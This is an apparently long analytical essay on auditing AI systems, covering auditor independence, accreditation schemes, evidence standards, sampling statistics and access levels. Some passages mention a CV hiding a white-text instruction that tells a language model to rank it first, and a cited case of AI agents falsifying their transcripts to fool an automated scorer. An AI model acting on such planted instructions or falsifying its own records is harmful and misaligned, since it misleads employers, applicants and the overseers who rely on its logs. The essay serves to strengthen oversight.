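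Honest reports would probably change AI companies' behaviour less than that of the plants in Gujarat. In the year before the experiment, the state's regulator cut off the electricity or water of about a tenth of the plants in the sample. Under Local Law 144, an employer doesn't have to act on a bad result, so better audits might expose biased tools without improving them. The 29 per cent figure comes from a market in which some auditors apparently invented their readings, so it doesn't show how often AI auditors mislead anyone.

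### Comparing the remedies

A regulator could assign auditors and pay them from a pool, which is the remedy closest to what worked in Gujarat. For hiring tools, vendors could pay into a fund run by the city, and the city would pick an auditor at random from a list of qualified firms with no conflict of interest. The appointment should last several years because an auditor may need weeks to understand a complex system. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books.

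Random assignment requires enough qualified auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms for a fairly standard set of measurements, while a specialised AI system may have only a few suitable auditors, some of whom advise its developer's competitors. Random assignment also removes the reward for a good reputation. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat's ordinary market. Bonuses for accuracy could replace that reward, but only for work that someone can recheck.

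The EU has taken a small step toward making auditors independent of the providers they assess. When the Commission has a notified body assess a system on its behalf, the provider still pays the assessor but apparently no longer chooses it.

Fixed fees are easier to introduce. They stop a company from paying more for a better result and, if the fee covers a proper audit, stop auditors from competing by doing less work. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required the agencies to be paid up front. But auditors on a fixed fee still hope to be hired again, so the fee is a weak safeguard while the company chooses the auditor.

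Mandatory rotation limits how long an auditor can hope to be rehired. The Digital Services Act allows ten years, compared with three in Gujarat. A shorter limit would force new auditors to learn the system more often, and each change would give the company another chance to shop for a lenient auditor. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation of audit firms when Congress debated the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but the final Act did not require it.

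A ban on selling other services to audit clients is worthwhile because income from those services can far exceed the audit fee. It will hurt small firms that depend mainly on consulting, though they can still advise companies they do not audit. Twelve months before and after the audit seems a reasonable period, but the ban should cover every other service to the client, including the financial audits that the EU's platform rules allow. Otherwise, the largest firms will keep their conflict of interest while smaller competitors have to give up work.

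Disclosing refused and terminated audits takes little work and could have a large effect. In the calculation above, a system that passes its first audit has a 92 per cent probability of being compliant. If readers know that another auditor has already rejected the same system, the probability falls to 41 per cent, and after two rejections it falls to 4 per cent. The company may have repaired the system in the meantime, in which case the new auditor should state what changed.

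Under Article 45 of the AI Act, notified bodies must tell one another about the approvals and certificates they refuse. Voluntary audits have no such requirement. A company could also sound out an auditor informally before signing anything, which would leave no engagement to disclose. Regulators could make this harder by requiring companies to register each audit before they share test results with the auditor.

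Registration, a full ban on auditors selling other services to the companies they audit, and rechecks of a random sample of audits look like the best place to start for hiring tools, because they do not depend on a large supply of auditors. Assigned auditors make more sense for systems that can do serious harm, where the danger of a false pass justifies the extra administration.

### When the auditor shares the company's technology

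Removing an auditor's financial ties does not help if the auditor uses an AI model that makes the same mistakes as the system under audit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, published in September 2026, proposes a protocol for grading audits of AI agents, and audits by AI agents, from 0 to 3 on each of three scales.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technology shared with the audited system | Evidence |
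|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review their own work | Same model, version, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records with an outside witness, so later changes are detectable |
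| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays | No shared AI component, with fixed rule-based checks | Records from a protected environment, so fabrication is detectable too |

The whole audit gets the lowest of the three grades. If a regulator appoints the auditor but the auditor runs the company's own model on the agent's own account of its actions, the audit gets a 0.

The argument for the technology scale is that the errors of the system and the auditor may be correlated. If each misses a fault with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, both miss it with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 10 per cent, this probability is 1 per cent if the errors are independent and 10 per cent if they are perfectly correlated, in which case the auditor catches no faults that the system missed.

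Adding auditors does not fix a lack of independence. A panel of *n* auditors is worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent opinions, where *ρ* is the correlation between their opinions. The paper cites research in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges scored generated outputs rather than performing audits, so the correlation may be different for auditors.

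The paper also models how many faults various audits would reveal. An external firm that uses the audited system's model family would report 8.9 per cent of the faults in the worst case. An internal team with different technology and protected records would report 51.6 per cent. These percentages depend on values that the authors assumed rather than measured, such as that an internal team reports 60 per cent of the faults it finds and an external firm 90 per cent. If the internal team reported only 10 per cent of the faults it found, its advantage would disappear.

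The evidence from Gujarat casts doubt on even the 90 per cent figure. Auditors in the ordinary system there were external firms, and they reported violations only about a third as often as the rechecks found them. The model is a good reason to ask what technology an auditor uses, but not to prefer internal auditors.

Using the lowest grade as the overall grade stops a company from hiding a serious weakness behind two good scores, but it can also rank audits badly. In the paper's own model, the internal team just described does better than an audit with a 2 on every scale, yet the team would fail the suggested minimum for high-risk systems. The paper presents these minimums as placeholders until someone measures real audits.

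The paper's scores for the AI Act on the first scale seem too high. Assessment by a notified body gets a 3 and internal control gets a 1. But the provider usually chooses and pays the notified body, which is a 2 by the paper's definition. Internal control can be a 0, because Annex VI allows the engineers who built a system to assess it.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* points out that Local Law 144's definition of an independent auditor covers only the first scale, and proposes adding minimum grades for the other two. According to the paper, a conventional audit is enough for a simple classifier that scores applications for a human to decide on. For such a tool, shared technology matters mainly if the auditor also uses AI. An audit firm that has a language model review the vendor's risk assessment should therefore name the model in its report and ask whether the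 vendor used the same model to write the assessment.

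## Checking the auditor's competence and who oversees it

An auditor with no conflict of interest can still miss a serious fault because they don't know how to look for it. The rules on AI audits cover competence less thoroughly than independence. New York City's rule on hiring tools does not require a bias auditor to have any qualification or training. In a White House accord of 29 September 2026, several large AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called for minimum qualifications. This proposal addresses a real gap, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from such a rule.

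### What an AI auditor has to know

A team auditing a hiring tool needs someone who knows statistics and how to test models, and who can judge whether the test data resemble real applicants and design tests the vendor did not think of. The team also needs security skills, because an applicant could hide an instruction in white text on a CV, telling a language model to rank that CV first. An auditor who tested only ordinary CVs would not discover whether the trick works. Someone must also know which decisions the law covers and which data it allows. The team needs audit method too, such as tracing a reported figure back to the original records and documenting the work so that others can check it.

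Accounting firms are strong in audit method and often employ lawyers and security specialists. According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, the profession considers itself "ideally positioned" to meet that demand. Testing laboratories are stronger in statistics and model testing. Two cases in Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), *Outsider Oversight*, suggest that neither background is enough.

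The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had the technical skill to measure how face recognition errors differed between demographic groups, but it tested these products for years without doing so. It measured the differences only after outside researchers had exposed the problem, and it then found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. The accounting firm PwC, despite its long experience of auditing accounts, missed major violations when it inspected working conditions in factories, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

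An audit team should include people from different fields, such as law and engineering, but they must understand something of each other's work. A lawyer who cannot follow the test report will not notice if the engineer tested the wrong decision.

In a study that Raji, Xu and colleagues cite, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made such inspections more accurate and consistent. An overseer of AI auditors should therefore compare their work as well as check their certificates.

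### How AI auditors worked in 2022

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) was the first broad survey of AI auditing. The researchers identified 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved AI audits or was relevant to them, interviewed ten leading figures and received 152 survey responses. Only 56 of the respondents had taken part in an audit.

Only 7 per cent of the auditors surveyed used a standardised framework and set of tools. "There are literally no standards," said an internal audit lead at a social media company. Although 82 per cent of respondents supported disclosure in principle, of the 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, seven linked to some documentation and four to results.

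Almost all respondents to a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues (95 per cent) wanted the law to require audits, but they ranked formal accreditation of auditors among the three lowest of 13 priorities for regulation. Most respondents were not auditors, so the ranking does not show that auditors opposed being checked. Respondents may have seen little point in accreditation without an agreed standard for assessing auditors. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, worried that the law would define "audited" too narrowly. Costanza-Chock and colleagues still recommended a formal system for evaluating auditors, which might include accreditation.

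The field has changed since the survey, which was done before New York began enforcing its law and while the AI Act was still a draft. Most respondents were also American. The survey still suggests that many of today's most experienced AI auditors learned the job without common standards, so years of experience are weak evidence of competence.

### The chain of oversight

Trust in an AI certificate usually depends on several checks. BSI, the British standards body, audits companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS and RvA, the national accreditation bodies of the UK and the Netherlands, accredited BSI for this work after examining its procedures and staff. UKAS can suspend or withdraw its accreditation if BSI does poor work. The British government appointed UKAS and can replace it if it performs poorly.

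Each body further along the chain of oversight sees less of the AI system. BSI's auditors read the company's records. UKAS reads BSI's files and watches some of its audits, while the government normally sees neither the files nor the audits. A mistake in an audit can easily go unnoticed unless UKAS happens to check that audit or somebody complains.

The chain of oversight does not always end with a public authority. ANAB, which accredits many American certification bodies, is a private organisation. It granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to the accounting firm Sensiba. The final rules on what those certifiers must know about AI came ten months later.

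### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, lists many of the requirements.

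Every member of an audit team must be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems, auditing principles, and how to monitor an AI management system. Members may divide the more technical knowledge of the client's activity among themselves. For example, a team auditing a company that uses AI for image recognition and fraud detection needs competence in both, but no single auditor needs both. Together, the team must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the responsible part of the management system. The staff who review the audit report and decide on the certificate need much of the same knowledge, including knowledge of AI.

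The certifier must also have insurance or equivalent cover in proportion to its clients' turnover. Its conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than the general ones and ban it from advising its clients about AI, data protection, information security or risk management.

The main weakness is that the certifier defines how much its auditors must know. One certifier might require a degree in machine learning and another a week-long course, and the accreditation body would have to decide whether each was reasonable. The standard also covers only audits of management systems, so an auditor who meets it may not know how to test a hiring tool for bias.

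### Notified bodies and the PIP scandal

The EU's AI Act requires closer vetting of notified bodies. An organisation applies to become one through the notifying authority of its own member state. It must have enough permanent staff with technical, legal and scientific knowledge of the types of AI it will assess, and enough expertise of its own to judge any work it subcontracts. It must also have liability insurance, unless the state accepts liability. It can support its application with an accreditation certificate or other documents. The Commission and the other member states then have two weeks to object if there is a certificate, and two months otherwise. The authority can later restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, and the Commission can investigate doubts about a body's competence.

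An approved body can still check too little, as happened with the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). In 2010, French authorities discovered that PIP had filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved kind. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, but never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an examination of the implants.

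Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that checking delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. However, if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. The court added that their work was meant to protect patients, but it left the conditions for compensation to national law.

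National courts then disagreed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017. In France, a commercial court had found TÜV Rheinland liable to other claimants in 2013, but an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018, and the Paris court of appeal found the company negligent in 2021, more than a decade after the discovery of the fraud.

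The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to make an unannounced audit at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but does not require any to be unannounced. This seems a mistake, because a company can change its software more easily than PIP could change the silicone in its implants. A face-identification company could submit one version of its system for assessment and sell another, and a notified body that looked only at the submitted version would not know. An unannounced check of the version in use would serve the same purpose as checking PIP's invoices. The AI Act also does not specify when a notified body must compensate people harmed by a system it wrongly approved, so courts in different countries could again decide victims' claims differently.

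### The UK's plan to certify people first

The UK has no general law requiring AI audits, so its government has concentrated on the quality of audit providers. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), compared three options for the government: support certificates for individual professionals, certify particular processes such as a bias audit, or rely on the accreditation of whole firms.

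DSIT chose to start with individuals. It feared that certifying processes would suggest a consensus on methods where none existed, and would make firms slow to update their methods. Certification could also be too expensive for small firms. In cybersecurity, approval under the Common Criteria scheme took an average of six months to a year, and many firms opted out because of the cost. Accrediting firms was difficult because their services differ so much. DSIT also considered it too early for a regulated professional body, since there was no agreement yet on which skills the profession needed.

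In June 2026 the government launched an AI Assurance Consortium, chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT. The consortium has a year to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to work out what information auditors need from their clients, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step*. A professional certificate may follow, perhaps starting with auditors.

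In 2025 DSIT found no certificate in AI assurance from an organisation accredited by UKAS. In August 2026 PECB, a training and certification company, obtained UKAS accreditation to certify people who implement or audit AI management systems (PECB, 2026). Employers can now check that an independent body has vetted the exam, but the certificate covers auditing a company's procedures, not testing a model.

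DSIT's approach is a sensible first step, though a voluntary code will do little about auditors who ignore it. Certifying individuals also doesn't stop a firm from naming its best-qualified auditor in the proposal and then sending a trainee to do the work.

### Private schemes

American accountants are trying to combine their skills with those of technical testers. In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) jointly launched what they called the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

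The offering combines a SOC 2 examination with one called AIUC-1. In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant assesses an organisation's controls over its information systems. The AICPA is consulting on changes to the SOC 2 criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). AIUC-1 tests AI agents. It covers data protection, limits on what the agent may do, resistance to attack and prevention of errors, according to Fieldguide (2026), a company whose agents have passed it. Assessors repeat the technical tests every quarter, which suits software that changes often.

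AIUC-1 has its own accreditation for assessors. Sensiba held provisional accreditation before receiving full accreditation on 4 November (Sensiba, 2026). Schellman was the first authorised assessor, so Desai, of Schellman, had a direct interest in calling the joint offering a promising step.

| Scheme | Whom it approves | What they examine | Who checks the approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certification bodies | A company's procedures for managing AI | Other accreditation bodies, and in some countries the government |
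| AI Act designation | Notified bodies | Certain high-risk systems and the provider's quality management | The European Commission and other member states |
| PECB certificate | Individuals | A company's procedures for managing AI | UKAS |
| AIUC-1 accreditation | Assessment firms | The behaviour and safeguards of AI agents | No public authority |

The joint offering covers more of the necessary skills than a SOC 2 examination alone. But the organisations that write and sell the standards also benefit when more companies buy the examinations, and no public authority has a duty to intervene if the standards become too easy. AIUC also insures AI agents, which may help, since an insurer loses money when a badly tested agent fails. The strength of that incentive will depend on how many certified companies it insures.

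### How other industries oversee their auditors

Raji, Xu and colleagues compared 13 audit systems in the United States, ten of them third-party audits. In six of the ten, the audited company chooses and pays a private auditor, who must have accreditation or similar official recognition. Public officials conduct the audits in the other four. The table shows some of their examples, with New York's hiring audits added for comparison.

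| Subject of the audit | Who chooses and pays | Auditor | Accreditation | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's products | The company | Private | Yes | No |
| Organic food | The company | Private | Yes | No |
| Company accounts | The company | Private | Yes | Yes |
| Greenhouse gas reports in California | The company | Private | Yes | Yes |
| Nursing homes | The regulator | Public | No | No |
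| Hiring tools in New York City | The employer or vendor | Private | No | No |

New York's arrangement is unusual because it lets companies choose private auditors whom nobody has vetted. The comparison with other regimes, such as those for toys and organic vegetables, does not prove that accreditation works, and the paper acknowledges that its evidence is selective. But the legislators who created those regimes evidently thought it unwise to leave auditors unvetted.

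One proposal would create an oversight board for AI auditors, either inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest institution. The board would set audit standards, monitor auditors and discipline those who broke the rules. It could also vet auditors before they received access to confidential systems. Under the same proposal, auditors would be accredited by a professional organisation rather than licensed by the state, partly because licensing tends to reduce the supply of services. Studies of American accountants found that changes in licensing requirements had no meaningful effect on quality. Accreditation would also be open to public-interest groups, law firms and journalists, who have uncovered many of the harms that companies' own auditors missed.

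Their main model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal. It registers firms that audit US public companies, sets their standards, inspects their work and can punish them. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years.

PCAOB staff reported that in 39 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2024, the firm had not obtained enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46 per cent in 2023. For the four largest firms, the figure fell from 26 to 20 per cent. The accounts in these audits were not necessarily wrong. Inspectors also select many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But financial auditing has detailed standards, compulsory exams and a century of practice. It would be surprising if AI auditors, who have had few of these advantages,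 did better.

Inspections also seem to improve audits. Raji, Xu and colleagues cite research in which firms that the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it could not, which were mostly foreign. Another study found that inspections raised quality by driving weaker auditors out of the market.

### Is an oversight body worth the cost?

The last finding is also the best argument against an oversight body for AI auditors. Unlike financial auditing, AI auditing may not have enough good firms to replace the weak ones it loses. If an audit is compulsory, a shortage of auditors delays every company that needs one. The UK had more than 524 companies in its AI assurance market in 2024, but DSIT found that independent third-party firms were a relatively small part of it.

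Strict requirements could also keep out small firms that do good work. For example, ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to hold insurance in proportion to their clients' turnover, so a five-person firm may be unable to afford the cover it needs to certify a very large technology company. The rule makes sense as protection for people who suffer losses, but it favours large certifiers regardless of who understands AI best.

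Large firms can also influence the rules. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital. The UK's consortium will help decide what information auditors should be able to demand, and its industry advisory group, led by techUK, represents companies that build and use AI as well as those that buy it. Companies that build and use AI know what is practical, but they have reasons to limit what auditors can demand. An oversight body would also need technical staff, and most qualified people work for audit firms or AI companies, or hope to work for them.

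Even without capture, a fair oversight body might push work toward incumbents, because the four largest accounting firms do better than average in the PCAOB's inspections. That would be worth accepting if they also do better AI audits, but there is no evidence yet that they do. This is a reason to judge AI auditors by their work instead of by their size or their record with company accounts.

These drawbacks are good arguments against a demanding licence but weaker ones against inspection. An oversight body could register any auditor who meets a few basic conditions, recheck a sample of their work as in the Gujarat experiment, publish the results and remove those who repeatedly fail, however well known they are. Small new firms could then start work quickly.

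The body would have to choose carefully which audits to check. If it checked 10 per cent of all audits at random, an auditor who did ten audits a year would have an 88 per cent chance of being checked at least once within two years, but one who did two a year would have only a 34 per cent chance. It would be better to check at least one audit by every auditor within, say, their first year, and then to check more of the audits where a mistake could do serious harm.

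New York would be a good place to try this because its bias audits are compulsory, fairly uniform and small enough to repeat cheaply. A handful of statisticians could redo the audits' calculations and question the auditors about their choice of data. To limit capture, most of the body's board should come from outside the audit firms and the companies they audit, and its inspectors should have to wait before taking a job with either. A levy on each audit could fund the body, though it would raise prices slightly.

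## Gathering and verifying the evidence

An independent and competent auditor still has to check whether the company's claims about its system are true. Lam and colleagues divide the criterion audit into five steps: scoping, submission of documents, verification, a report and a certificate. They wrote the procedure for indirect verification, but an auditor who runs tests directly can follow most of it.

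### The five steps

During scoping, the auditor uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn what the system includes, how people use it and which tests the company has run. The main danger is setting the scope too narrowly. Suppose a hiring vendor describes the model that ranks applicants but leaves out a simple filter that first removes everyone without a degree. The auditor could approve the ranking and miss most of the rejections. Comparing the number of applicants with the number the model scored could catch the omission. If 10,000 people applied and the model scored only 6,000, something else rejected the other 4,000.

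AI assessments are often narrow in scope. Davis and colleagues cite research in which more than 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI applied to the model and only 3 per cent to the full system. Aerospace auditors have to test at the same level as the requirement, so they must test the whole system for faults that could occur at that level. Even in aerospace, a change to control software went into service without adequate review before two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes killed 346 people.

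The company then submits evidence for each criterion. The auditor forms an initial opinion and asks for more documents or interviews where there is too little evidence. If the company has withheld unfavourable results, the auditor may notice that numbers are missing from the sequence of test reports, or that a report covers a different model version from the one on sale.

The auditor then verifies the documents, because a persuasive document can still be false. The auditor might read the original messages in which staff discussed a test, or watch an engineer repeat a calculation. The repeated calculation can mislead if the engineer uses an extract that somebody has already cleaned, because the result will match a report based on the same file. To check for this, the auditor can have the engineer draw the records again from the live database and compare the totals. The auditor reaches a final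 opinion on each criterion only after these checks.

The auditor then writes the report, which must at least state whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. Lam and colleagues would let the company read the report before publication, but only to point out factual errors or important omissions. A company could use this review to soften the conclusions. If the auditor keeps every draft and a list of the changes the company requested, a later reviewer can see whether a finding became milder without new evidence.

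Finally, the vendor receives a certificate that records whether the system passed or failed. The certificate should identify the exact version the auditor examined, so that buyers can tell if the vendor is using it to sell a later version.

### Which evidence is strongest?

The table lists common kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, using the claim that a vendor tests its hiring tool before every release.

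| Evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by staff | An engineer says that the team always runs the test | The engineer may be mistaken or want to please a manager |
| Document | A signed test report for each release | Staff can write it afterwards or leave out bad results |
| System log | Automatic records of when each test ran | The company may be able to change the log |
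| Test the auditor watches | An engineer runs the test in front of the auditor | The engineer may choose easy data, and the auditor sees only one run |
| Test the auditor runs | The auditor scores fresh applications | The test may differ from real use |

This ranking broadly follows the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, an American standard on evidence in financial audits, which does not bind AI auditors. The standard treats evidence auditors obtain directly as more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly, and information from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than information from inside the company alone. Questioning staff is never enough by itself to show that a control works. Watching them work is better, but it covers only the period observed, and people may work more carefully when an auditor is watching.

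Under the same standard, collecting more evidence does not make up for poor quality. If ten engineers say the tool is fair because they have all seen the same dashboard, the auditor has one piece of evidence and should check the dashboard. When two sources disagree, the auditor has to resolve the conflict instead of choosing the more convenient source.

The table ranks evidence by reliability, but reliable evidence is of little use if it doesn't address the auditor's question. An auditor may learn more about a hiring tool from a log of real rejections than from a test on unrealistic CVs. Staff statements can also be more valuable than their rank suggests. An engineer who says "we stopped running that test in March" has little reason to invent it, and the documents on file might not mention it.

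Logs need particular care when the system under audit is an AI agent with access to the computers that record its actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a case in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking exercise. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. METR found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of those it evaluated. An auditor should therefore check whether the system could write to its own log, and look for a second record that the system could not access.

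### How much evidence is enough?

Financial auditors use the audit risk model to decide how much work to do. Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves something seriously wrong. PCAOB's *AS 1101* makes it depend on three other risks. Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error arises in the first place, before the company's own checks. Control risk is the chance that those checks fail to prevent or catch the error. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures also miss it. The standard gives no formula, but the usual version, which appears in AccountingTools' *Audit risk model definition*, multiplies them:

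audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor will accept a 5 per cent risk of approving a vendor's bias figures when they are seriously wrong. The vendor combined data from several employers, which makes mistakes likely, so the auditor puts inherent risk at 0.8. The vendor's reviewers seem to catch about half of such mistakes, so control risk is 0.5. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5 per cent. If the auditor discovers that nobody did the reviews, control risk rises to 1 and the limit on detection risk falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.8, or 6.25 per cent.

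The auditor can use these limits to calculate how many records to check. Suppose the figures would be seriously wrong if at least 1 per cent of a large set of records contained an error. If that many are faulty, a random sample of 207 records has at most a 12.5 per cent chance of containing none of them. If the auditor loses confidence in the vendor's reviewers and so needs to bring that chance down to 6.25 per cent, the sample must grow by a third, to 276 records.

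Lam and colleagues note that the European rules for auditing large online platforms also name these three risks. For an AI system, however, the values assigned to them are judgements, and an inherent risk of 0.8 mostly reflects how concerned the auditor is. Auditors of company accounts can draw on decades of experience of where errors occur, but nobody has comparable records for hiring tools, let alone for a model released last month.

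Control risk is hard to judge because a safeguard may work in one place and be absent in another. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. An auditor who tested the filters only on Anthropic's public products might have found them working and assigned a low control risk.

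An error in estimating one of the risks causes a proportional error in the audit risk. If the auditor in the hiring example assumes a control risk of 0.5 when it is 1, and works to a detection risk of 12.5 per cent, the audit risk is 10 per cent instead of 5. Multiplying the risks also treats detection risk as independent of the company's failures. In practice, a vendor that overlooked a group of applicants will probably leave that group out of both its own reviews and the data it gives the auditor.

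The model is still useful for planning, because it makes auditors do more work where the company's controls are weak. It would be misleading to publish "5 per cent audit risk" as if someone had measured it.

### What a sample can prove

Auditors usually test only a sample of what they want to assess, and the size of the sample limits what they can conclude. Suppose a system passes all 300 of an auditor's independent trials. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. When there are no failures, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so 3,000 trials without a failure would lower it to about 0.1 per cent.

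Even a low limit can allow a lot of harm. A system that handles a million requests a month could fail nearly 1,000 times and still be within the 0.1 per cent limit. The result also depends on finding no failures. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent, and the auditor would need 473 trials with no more than one failure to bring it back down. The auditor should choose the number of trials beforehand, so that nobody can keep adding trials until the figures look good.

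These calculations also assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the auditor writes 30 applications and rewords each one ten times. If the system always treats all ten versions of an application alike, the auditor effectively has 30 trials instead of 300, and the limit is about 10 per cent. Large automated test sets often contain this kind of repetition, so the auditor may have learned less than the number of test questions suggests.

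The limits hold only for conditions like those in the test. A test on three thousand CVs in English from office workers is weak evidence of how a tool treats nurses who apply in Spanish. It is also weak evidence of how the tool behaves if the vendor changes the model or an employer switches on a setting that the auditor did not use.

An auditor may reasonably choose suspicious cases, such as applicants whose scores changed after a manual correction, because this is a good way to find faults. But the PCAOB does not let auditors project results from hand-picked items to the whole population. If 12 of 40 suspicious records are wrong, the auditor cannot conclude that 30 per cent of all records are wrong. To estimate the overall rate, the auditor needs a random sample.

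Sometimes auditors do not need to sample, because a program can check every past decision in a log. This removes the uncertainty about those decisions, but future decisions remain uncertain, particularly if somebody is trying to make the system fail. For example, an applicant might hide instructions in a CV, and tests on ordinary CVs may not show how the system would respond.

### What different kinds of access allow

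With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. White-box access also covers the model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the calculations it makes for each input. Grey-box access lies between the two. Auditors may also receive training records and other information about how the company built the system, or speak to its staff.

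| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send inputs and study the outputs | How the system behaved on these inputs, and how often it fails on similar ones |
| Inside the model | Study internal calculations, search for weaknesses systematically, retrain a copy | Whether there is evidence of hidden abilities, or of reliance on information the model should ignore |
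| Training and development records | Examine data, code, design decisions and internal test results | Where a fault probably came from, and what the company knew about it |
| Staff interviews | Ask how people did the work | Whether practice seems to match the written procedures, if other evidence agrees |

Internal access does not include everything else in the table. An auditor with a complete copy of a model might still not know which data the company used to train it, or that the company's engineers had found a problem and decided to ignore it. But development records alone would not show how the system behaves today.

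Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make the best-known case for going beyond queries. A system can receive too many different inputs for auditors to try them all, so they have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a failure that only a strange string of characters would trigger. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can rule out such a failure. The 95 per cent limits above are consistent with this, because they describe how often a system fails in ordinary use and allow for rare failures.

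Internal access makes the search for failures more efficient. The auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, then follow the changes that bring the model closer to failing. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as attacks on open models, whose workings anyone could inspect. An auditor can also fine-tune a copy of a model (train it a little further) to see whether an ability the developer tried to remove comes back.

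Queries also show only the combined effect of a system's parts. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request because the model has learned to refuse, or because a separate filter blocks the answer. An auditor who sees only the refusal cannot tell which, but the difference matters if a customer can switch the filter off.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to users' political views. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to look for pandering in its conversations. With internal access, the auditor can try to work out from the model's internal calculations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If nobody can extract that information, the model is less likely to be using it. This is only evidence, because a better method might still find the information, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these techniques are imperfect.

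Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend query access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries produce evidence of how the system behaves, work for any type of model and expose fewer secrets than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, because query access can be necessary for every audit but insufficient for many.

### An experiment on access

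Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what deeper access adds. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, varying how much of the audited model the networks could see, how many queries they got and how large the networks were.

In the fairness task, the network estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries and a larger network improved the estimates most, while access to the model's internals usually added little. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

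The result was quite different when the network had to detect cheating, where a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to another input. Goyal and colleagues scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When the network saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the detection score stayed near 0.5 however many queries it had. The detection score rose by 0.08 on average when the network could see the model's raw score, and rose further when it could see certain internal layers.

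In the third task, the network classified whether large language models were lying. It averaged 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no internal access, and 0.92 with only 100 examples and access to one internal layer. Access to deeper layers generally added little. But the average for the best-equipped networks fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when Goyal and colleagues tested them on new kinds of lies.

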